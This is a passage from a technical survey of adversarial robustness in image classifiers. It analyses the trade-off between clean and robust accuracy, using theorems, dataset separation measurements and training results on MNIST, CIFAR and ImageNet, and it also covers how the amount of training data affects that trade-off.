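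If the new dataset has a different resolution, the perturbation budget must be converted before it is applied. When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, keeping the mean squared error fixed multiplies the ℓ2 budget by 6.25, while keeping the ℓ2 budget fixed divides the allowed mean squared error by 39. On Food-30, this choice alone determines whether the larger images appear easier or harder to defend.

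## Measuring what robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. The drop can be too small to measure on MNIST, but it averages about 14 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Researchers disagree about whether any of this drop is unavoidable. The best-known argument for an unavoidable drop relies on a synthetic distribution, so it needs the same scrutiny as the theorems about high dimension.

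### A distribution on which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

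With p = 0.95, the strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is a small distance η from zero, on the correct side.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The sign of any one of them is right about 51% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Averaging them keeps the mean at 0.03 but divides the standard deviation by √10,000, which leaves 0.01:

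$$\frac1d\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\eta y,\;\frac1d\right)$$

The average is now centred three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. With any number d of weak features, the sign is right at least this often if η is at least 3/√d.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06 here, can move every weak feature by that much towards the wrong class. This shifts each weak feature's mean from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the average of these features now gives the wrong class 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

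Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. Clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, which a classifier can reach using only the strong feature.

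The proof depends on the inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different classes. These make up 5% of clean inputs, and on them the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 1% of all inputs wrong, so it has to side with the weak features on at least four-fifths of these. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite class. They now disagree with the strong feature on 95% of inputs, and this time the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell the difference, so it still sides with the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and is right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%. (On the remaining 5%, all the features point to the wrong class. A classifier that contradicted them would lose far more on clean data than it gained under attack.)

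More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. The training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η at least 4/√d), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% on both.

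The theorem requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attack budget large enough to reverse the weak features. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack. If the budget were η/2, the attacker could only halve the weak features' advantage. In the example, their average would still be right about 93% of the time under attack. With 40,000 weak features instead of 10,000, it would be right 99.87% of the time, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy would be negligible.

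Tsipras and colleagues found that MNIST somewhat resembles this distribution. A linear classifier trained to tell fives from sevens gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adding such pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### Distances between classes in real datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image datasets lack the overlap between classes that puts accuracy and robustness in conflict. They measured separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. If this distance is more than twice the perturbation budget, an attacker can't turn two images from different classes into the same image.

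| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget in the study | Twice the budget | Separation within the training set | Separation between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass. MNIST would also pass at its usual budget of 0.3, but by a much smaller margin, because twice that budget is 0.6.

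SVHN and Restricted ImageNet passed only after Yang and colleagues removed a few training images. One SVHN picture appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another was very noisy and evidently mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet had three pictures that were each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. Leaving these out is reasonable because, although a contradictory pair forces at least one error, a handful of errors among tens of thousands of images can't account for a loss of several percentage points.

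Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and write 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set of all possible images of class i. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each of these sets and picks the nearest:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\;\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. An attack smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image stays within r of its own class and more than r from the others, and the classifier's answer does not change. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attack of size 0.031 leaves a training image within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any training image of another class.

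The classifier's scores also change gradually as the input moves. If each distance is divided by r, no score changes faster than 1/r per unit of movement, a property called local Lipschitzness. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification, and that better training methods should be able to remove it.

### Why separation is weak evidence

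The proof depends on every possible image of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Eykholt and colleagues' nearest-image defence has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that very similar images from different classes must be rare, if they exist, because none turned up in the test sets.

That argument gives limited reassurance, because separation in the ℓ∞ norm is easy to achieve. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness levels. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the separation within the training set was still 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.231 on MNIST, both more than twice the budget. Random labels on new images can't be predicted, so passing this separation test does not show that an accurate classifier can be learned, let alone a robust one. The test is more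 informative at MNIST's customary budget of 0.3, where the real labels pass and the random ones fail.

The average distances support the same conclusion. In CIFAR-10, the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 away on average with the true labels and 0.476 away with random ones. If images of the same class were usually much closer together than images of different classes, the true labels would give a clearly larger average. A classifier that gave each new photograph the label of its nearest training image in this norm would therefore do poorly.

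Samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the test too. In the example with 10,000 weak features, each feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so any two inputs differ by several units in at least one feature. Among 50,000 examples, even the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, while twice the budget is 0.12. The theorem still holds for this distribution. Yang and colleagues are right that its classes overlap, because Gaussian tails extend without limit, but the overlap would not appear in any realistic sample. The conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the small shift in each feature's mean, which the distance between individual examples does not measure.

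Yang and colleagues also checked that neural networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They trained networks on the test images, and clean and robust accuracy both reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent robustness on those images, but the experiment doesn't show how to learn such a classifier from other images.

If no two images from different classes in a dataset are within twice the budget of each other, the pairing bound of Bhagoji and colleagues is zero, so separation rules out that obstacle. But the patterns that distinguish classes in new photographs may still be too small to survive an attack. Tsipras and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't prove accuracy and robustness can go together, since people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle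 patterns that people ignore.

### Measured costs

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the four datasets. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD at the same budgets as before.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Change in points | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.20% | 99.31% | +0.1 | 97.21% |
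| SVHN | 0.031 | 95.85% | 91.68% | −4.2 | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.81% | 83.51% | −10.3 | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.47% | 90.33% | −3.1 | 82.25% |

The MNIST gain is only 11 test images out of 10,000 in a single training run, so it is best treated as no change. A larger MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.48%.

Robust training avoids an accuracy loss here partly because the attack budget is a third of the usual one. Tsipras and colleagues' MNIST network had 99.31% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 99.36% when trained against attacks of size 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. In other experiments at 0.3, Ding and colleagues' network lost 0.1 percentage points and Eykholt and colleagues' lost 1.1. The loss on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 has therefore ranged from 0.1 to about two points.

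Defending small grey images sometimes reduces accuracy more than this. In Ding and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the original pictures but by only 1.1 on their outlines, which is good evidence that the images themselves affect how much accuracy is lost.

Beliefs about whether adversarial training reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 have also changed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) noted that adversarial training had not reduced clean accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10 in earlier work, but did on ImageNet. PGD training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around ten points. Anyone claiming that robustness does not reduce accuracy should therefore state the attack and budget used in training as well as the dataset.

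### Comparing datasets at the same budget

In Yang and colleagues' results, robust training appears to reduce accuracy less on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the Restricted ImageNet budget of 0.005 is only about 1.3 brightness levels, a sixth of the CIFAR-10 budget. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) gives clean accuracies on full ImageNet at several budgets for models trained with the same procedure. The table lists them alongside the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues.

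| ℓ∞ training budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.20% | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% |
| 0.5/255 | not given | 66.13% | 73.73% | 75.82% |
| 1/255 | not given | 63.46% | 72.05% | 74.65% |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 59.63% | 69.10% | 72.35% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 52.49% | 63.86% | 68.41% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 42.11% | 54.53% | 60.82% |

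At the same budget, the ImageNet ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network. At 8/255, it loses 21.3 points and the CIFAR-10 network loses 12.6. At 2/255 and 4/255, it loses at least twice as much as the CIFAR-10 network. The losses are similar at the customary budgets, 12.6 points at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 11.9 points at 4/255 for ImageNet, because researchers chose a smaller budget for ImageNet.

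Even at an equal ℓ∞ budget, the comparison is not fair in every respect, because ImageNet images have more pixels and the task has a hundred times as many classes. But it does show that the small accuracy loss on Restricted ImageNet is of little use for predicting the loss on full ImageNet at 4/255. The full-ImageNet ResNet-50 lost only 3.7 points at 1/255, close to the 3.1 that Yang and colleagues measured on Restricted ImageNet at a slightly larger budget.

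The loss in accuracy also depends on the size of the network. At 4/255, the loss on ImageNet was 17.3 points for the ResNet-18, 11.9 for the ResNet-50 and 8.6 for the wider version. A study that used only the smallest network would report about twice the loss of one that used only the largest.

### How the training recipe changes the cost

A common way to limit the loss of accuracy is to train on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues tried an equal mixture, which worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

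| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | all attacked | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | half clean, half attacked | 99.17% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | all attacked | 79.57% | 41.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | half clean, half attacked | 84.72% | 37.56% |

On MNIST, the mixture recovered nearly all the lost clean accuracy and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 5 of the 12.6 lost points and reduced robust accuracy by more than 4 points. Someone who had tested the mixture only on MNIST might reasonably have thought it solved the problem.

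Mixing clean images into adversarial training can reduce robustness much more on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 against attacks of size 16/255 that aim for a randomly chosen wrong label. Training only on attacked images gave 39.2% robust accuracy against 2,000 steps of PGD. Adding the clean version of every image reduced it to 20.9%. They traced most of this loss to batch normalization, which is also central to the cases where adversarial examples improve clean accuracy.

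A dataset therefore allows a range of trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, and the training method determines which one a network reaches. Yang and colleagues also tested TRADES, which applies an adjustable penalty when an attack changes a network's output. On Restricted ImageNet, a weak penalty gave 92.27% clean and 79.90% robust accuracy, and a strong one gave 88.92% and 82.13%. The loss of clean accuracy was 1.2 points with the weak penalty and 4.6 points with the strong one, which gave about two points more robust accuracy.

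Yang and colleagues attribute much of the drop in accuracy to poor generalization, meaning that the networks do much better on training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% for the ordinary network. Nearly all of the drop therefore appears on new images. This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that the drop changes with the size of the training set.

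If poor generalization causes the drop in clean accuracy, a standard remedy for it should make the drop smaller. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, together with a method that adds the losses on clean and attacked images. On SVHN, dropout reduced the drop in clean accuracy, measured against ordinary networks trained in the same way, from 3.5 points to 1.5, and raised robust accuracy from 51.39% to 55.22%. On CIFAR-10, the drop shrank only from 9.9 points to 8.4, and robust accuracy fell from 41.75% to 40.24%. The SVHN result supports their explanation, but most of the drop on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

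More recent methods have achieved better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains each network over a range of perturbation budgets, with extra weight on clean images. It reports 92.08% clean accuracy and 43.45% accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18, and 94.19% and 48.27% for a larger network. Tsipras and colleagues' network had similar robustness at 8/255 but only 79.57% clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but a gap of more than 12 points suggests that much of the accuracy loss measured in 2018 was avoidable. Doubling the weight on clean images raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 92.77% and the larger network's to 94.56%. It also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy at 8/255 by 1.4 points but lowered the larger network's by 1.6.

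### When adversarial examples improve ImageNet accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can also make a network more accurate on clean images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called AdvProp, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It also raised the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best result at the time without extra training data.

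AdvProp changes how the network uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values according to their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so statistics computed over a mixture suit neither. AdvProp therefore adds a second set of normalization layers that only the attacked images pass through, while both kinds of image share all the other weights. It trains the network on the sum of the losses from both kinds and discards the second set of layers before testing.

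The clean images are essential. When Xie and colleagues trained the smaller EfficientNet-B3 only on attacked images, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. When they trained on attacked images first and clean ones afterwards, B3 scored 0.2 points lower than with ordinary training, while B7 scored 0.3 points higher.

The value of the separate normalization layers depends on the architecture. In the table, conventional adversarial training uses clean and attacked images but only one set of these layers. The budget is 4/255 throughout.

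| ImageNet network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Change with conventional adversarial training | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | +0.6 | +0.7 |

With the separate layers, the ResNets gained accuracy instead of losing it. EfficientNet-B7 gained almost as much without them, so a sufficiently capable network can apparently handle the mixture by itself. Size alone does not explain this, because even the ResNet-200 lost accuracy with conventional training.

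The attacks also have to be weak. Earlier ImageNet studies used a budget of 16/255 and always found a loss of accuracy, while Xie and colleagues used budgets between 1/255 and 4/255. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network they tested, reached 77.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 77.6% when trained against attacks of 1/255, and 77.1% at 4/255. B7 did best at the larger budgets.

AdvProp also needs much more computation. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, using seven times the computation of ordinary training. Generating the attacks took five-sevenths of that computation. When they shortened AdvProp training to match the computation of ordinary training, accuracy fell to 66.8%. Their faster version, which uses one-step attacks on a fraction of the images, reached 76.5% with the same computation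 as ordinary training, a gain of 0.3 points.

Adversarial training can also improve the clean accuracy of vision transformers under similar conditions. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) found that the gain depended on keeping a loss on clean images and building the perturbations at several spatial scales. Without these, adversarial training consistently lowered clean accuracy.

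There is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the gain in accuracy and the robustness belong to different sets of normalization layers. Xie and Yuille tested both sets in a ResNet-152. With the layers for clean images, the network had 79.3% clean accuracy, 0.4 points more than with ordinary training. With the layers for attacked images, it had 38.3% robust accuracy, close to the 39.2% from training only on attacked images. To get both, one would need to know whether each incoming image had been attacked. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same objection, that the type of each incoming image is unknown.

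The usual loss of clean accuracy reappears when clean images pass through the layers AdvProp uses for adversarial ones. Xie and colleagues' EfficientNet-B7 then scored 83.3%, 1.2 points below ordinary training, and B0 scored 73.7%, 3.6 points below. AdvProp is best understood as a way to use adversarial examples as extra training data. Its results are evidence against the claim that training on adversarial examples always harms clean accuracy, but not against a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in a single classifier.

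### How the baseline changes the answer

Papers on robust models often omit the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network, which makes the cost hard to judge. In July 2026, Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. For each model, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of several ordinary baselines. These included the best and the median entries on public leaderboards of ordinary classifiers, and a network of the same architecture with ordinary training. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. (The captions of some figures in the paper conflict with its tables, and these values are from the tables.)

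| Ordinary baseline | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the leaderboard | 12.0 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Median model on the leaderboard | 11.4 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Same architecture only | 7.9 | 14.0 | 8.5 |

Robust models appear to lose much more accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 when compared with the best ordinary model, but less when compared with the median one. ImageNet's leaderboard is far more varied, with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, so its best and median entries are far apart. When the robust and ordinary models share an architecture, the accuracy losses on the two datasets are within a percentage point of each other, although the attack budget on ImageNet is half as large.

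The leaderboard baselines show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model over the best ordinary one available. But they mix the effect of robust training with differences in architecture and training data. An ordinary model with the same architecture is the better baseline for judging whether a finding about robust training carries over to another dataset.

That comparison covers 90 of the 186 models: 41 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, 9 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet. For most of the others, Bunzel used a similar architecture as a stand-in, and the CIFAR-100 stand-ins are doubtful. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for the stand-in architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common choice for robust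 training, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than 6 points. For CIFAR-100, the average of 14.0 from exact matches is therefore more trustworthy than 17.5, even though it covers only ten models.

Even when a robust model and an ordinary model have exactly the same architecture, their training differs. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and public collections of models, and the robust models may have had longer training, better data augmentation or extra images. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional data. For ImageNet architectures with both an original and a later, improved training recipe, Bunzel used accuracies from the original. This probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it would against the best ordinary training.

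CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the fairest pair to compare because they differ mainly in their labels and researchers train similar architectures on both. With the same architecture, robustness lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, so finer labels seem to make the drop larger. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the drop would also grow if the strong feature became less reliable. For example, a pattern that survives an attack might be enough to identify a tree but not to tell an oak from a maple. The larger drop could also come from CIFAR-100 having fewer images per class.

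The ranking also depends on whether one compares the loss with the network's original accuracy or with its original error rate. With Bunzel's median baseline for each dataset, robust training removes about 8% of an ordinary network's correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CIFAR-100. But it roughly triples the number of errors on CIFAR-10, from 4% of images to 12%, and multiplies them by only about 1.6 on CIFAR-100, from 22% to 36%. The loss on MNIST also looks larger when compared with the original error rate. Tsipras and colleagues' network lost two points of accuracy at a budget of 0.3, which nearly quadrupled its error rate, from 0.69% to 2.63%.

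An average over all models since 2018 also overstates how much accuracy robust models lose today. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust models on each dataset are also more accurate on clean images than the average robust model, by 6 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet. Better architectures, more data and more computation have improved clean and robust accuracy together. Among exact matches, the change in clean accuracy ranges from a loss of 21.5 points for one CIFAR-100 model to a gain of 0.4 for one ImageNet model.

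To measure the loss of clean accuracy on a new dataset, one can train the same network with and without attacks, keeping the data, augmentation and amount of tuning the same. Repeating this at several attack budgets shows whether a small loss comes from the images or from a weak attacker. At each budget, one can vary the share of clean images or the strength of the penalty, then compare clean accuracies at equal robust accuracy. Measuring differences of a few tenths of a point, like those on MNIST, also requires several training runs with different random starting weights.

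## Varying the amount of training data

A network may fail on one dataset and succeed on another simply because the first has too few training examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 has only 500. Even 5,000 photographs of dogs probably capture less of the variation among dogs than 6,000 handwritten sevens capture among sevens. Training for robust accuracy usually takes more data than training for clean accuracy, and some findings about adversarial training reverse when the training set is small.

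### A distribution on which robustness needs more data

Besides the Bernoulli model, whose pixels have only two values, Schmidt and colleagues studied a Gaussian model with one cloud of points per class:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2=\sqrt d$$

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, d is the dimension, and σ is the amount of noise. The class centres are θ\* and −θ\*. A typical entry of θ\* has size 1, so the centres differ by about 2 in each coordinate.

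As in the Bernoulli model, a single example used as a template is enough to classify unaltered points with at most 1% error, provided σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

Robustness takes more examples. For ℓ∞ budgets up to ¼, Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging n examples gives at most 1% error under attack once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. They also proved that every learning algorithm has an expected error of almost ½ under attack when

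$$n\;\le\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

In the Bernoulli model, thresholding removes the need for extra data. Nothing can remove it here, because the bound covers every kind of classifier.

In the proof, a learner's best estimate of each coordinate of θ\* after n examples is the average over the examples, shrunk towards zero because the average is noisy. With few examples, every estimate is smaller than ε, even though together they identify the class. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimated centre from a point of class +1 and add it to a point of class −1. As far as the learner can tell, both classes now follow the same distribution centred at zero, so no rule does better than guessing. More examples make the estimates larger, until the attacker can no longer cancel them with changes of at most ε per coordinate.

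The bound is an average over randomly chosen centres. Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm with built-in knowledge about real images could need less data, and that real images may be less noisy than the model's data.

### The Gaussian model at the size of real images

The constants matter when d is the size of an image. In the version of the theorem with explicit constants, 64ε²√d examples are enough if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. With ε = 0.25, that is 112 examples for MNIST's 784 dimensions and 222 for CIFAR-10's 3,072. Both figures are far higher than necessary, because a more detailed bound in the same paper shows that one example is enough at this noise level. The explicit lower bound is less than one example at both sizes, so it does not rule out any training set size.

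The difference between clean and robust accuracy is easier to see with more noise. The table uses the noise level at which one example gives about 99% clean accuracy. In the table, every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1, the learner averages its examples, and ε = 0.25. The accuracies are for a typical draw, calculated from the Gaussian formulas.

| Dimension | Noise σ | Clean accuracy, one example | Robust accuracy, one example | Examples needed for 99% robust accuracy |
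|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 3.4 | 99% | about 75% | 4 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 4.8 | 99% | about 50% | 5 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 12.9 | 99% | about 0% | 14 |

All three problems are equally easy without an attack. Under attack, the classifier learned from one example gets worse as the dimension rises, and at ImageNet's dimension it is nearly always wrong. Training on 14 examples is enough to reach 99% accuracy under attack. Real networks train on tens of thousands of images and still do much worse, so the Gaussian model can explain why robustness needs more data but not why real networks need so much.

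### Training on subsets of real datasets

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. For SVHN they had more than 600,000 training images instead of the usual 73,257. At each subset size, they trained against several attack budgets and kept the best result for each test budget, so a poor choice of training budget would not distort the comparison.

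On all three datasets, models needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The SVHN result is the most informative of the three because its training set was large enough for the accuracy curves to flatten.

With the full training sets, the robust generalization gap (robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set) was small on MNIST but about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network correctly classified nearly all the training images under attack but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so most of its test errors under attack were on images it could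 otherwise classify.

The network was large enough to fit the attacked training images. But the gap does not show that CIFAR-10's only problem is having too few images, because how much data a network needs for robustness depends on the images themselves. Ding and colleagues' saturated version of CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images, yet networks trained on it were far more robust.

### How small samples reverse findings

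Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against ℓ2 attacks on training sets of increasing size. With few images, the gain was clearest on MNIST and smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As the training sets grew, the gain shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that attacked images act as extra training data, which helps most when a good classifier should ignore small changes anyway.

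Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, found almost the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 images, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, but by less as the training set grew. They extrapolated that enough data would eliminate this drop in accuracy.

They explained the trend with an invented regression problem. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side of one. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the correct function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. With few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is right at every whole number and only slightly wrong beside it. Adversarial training makes the function flat around each training example, and the resulting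 curve fits poorly where examples are missing. With 25,000 examples, the training set includes every whole number and adversarial training gives the better fit.

The staircase function is both accurate and robust, so the two goals do not conflict as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. The loss function is also convex, so training cannot have got stuck in a poor solution. Adversarial training does worse only because the robust function is more complicated and takes more data to learn. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct function flat everywhere, the robust function became simple, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

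On MNIST, as in the flat version, adversarial training at a budget of 0.3 lowered the clean error, most with small training sets. On the full dataset, its error was about the same as that of standard training. Tsipras and colleagues had measured a drop in clean accuracy on full MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to training that had not converged. When they chose the random starting weights differently, they saw no drop at the same level of robustness.

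The two CIFAR-10 results could describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with very small samples of around 100 images, adversarial training can slightly improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 too. As the training set grows, this small gain might therefore turn into a loss that later shrinks. But the two groups used different norms and perturbation budgets, and neither measured the whole curve under one set of conditions.

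Results with larger training sets favour the view that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from limited data. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra unlabelled images and a second network then trains adversarially on all the images. They cite a CIFAR-10 network trained this way that reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training without the extra images. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy, so more than 5 points of the loss remained.

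### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With small samples, adversarial training can reduce accuracy under the attack it trains against. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) showed this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* using Waterbirds, images of land and water birds pasted onto random backgrounds. Their attacker could darken or brighten the bird but not the background. Adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 training images, and higher with more. When the attacker instead blurred the bird as if it were moving, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with 20 images and raised it with 50. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a 2×2 square.

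A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong or because the attack changes its prediction. On 20 Waterbirds images, adversarial training slightly reduced how often attacks changed the network's predictions, but it increased mistakes on unattacked images by a larger amount.

Clarysse and colleagues proved that adversarial training can increase robust error for a linear classifier with fewer examples than dimensions. In their setup, the first coordinate indicates the class and the rest are noise. If the first coordinate is +6 or −6 and the attacker can shift it by 4.5 towards the other class, adversarial training reduces it to ±1.5. With so few examples, the classifier can also separate the training points using accidental patterns in the noise, which the attack does not change. Its weight on the first coordinate, relative to the noise, therefore falls to a quarter of what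 it was with ordinary training. With 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, their formula gives a robust error of roughly 2% for ordinary training and 30% for adversarial training.

Unlike the attacks in most robustness research, these are visible and target the object that determines the label. Schmidt and colleagues used small ℓ∞ perturbations, and in their subsampling experiments, training with the largest perturbation budget gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence that PGD training at 8/255 would do harm on a small set of photographs.

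| Study | Images and attack | Effect of adversarial training, small sample | Effect of adversarial training, large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ2 | Clean accuracy rises | Clean accuracy falls |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Clean accuracy rises | Almost no change |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | Clean accuracy falls | Clean accuracy falls by less |
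| Clarysse and colleagues | Waterbirds, lighting of the bird | Robust accuracy falls | Robust accuracy rises |

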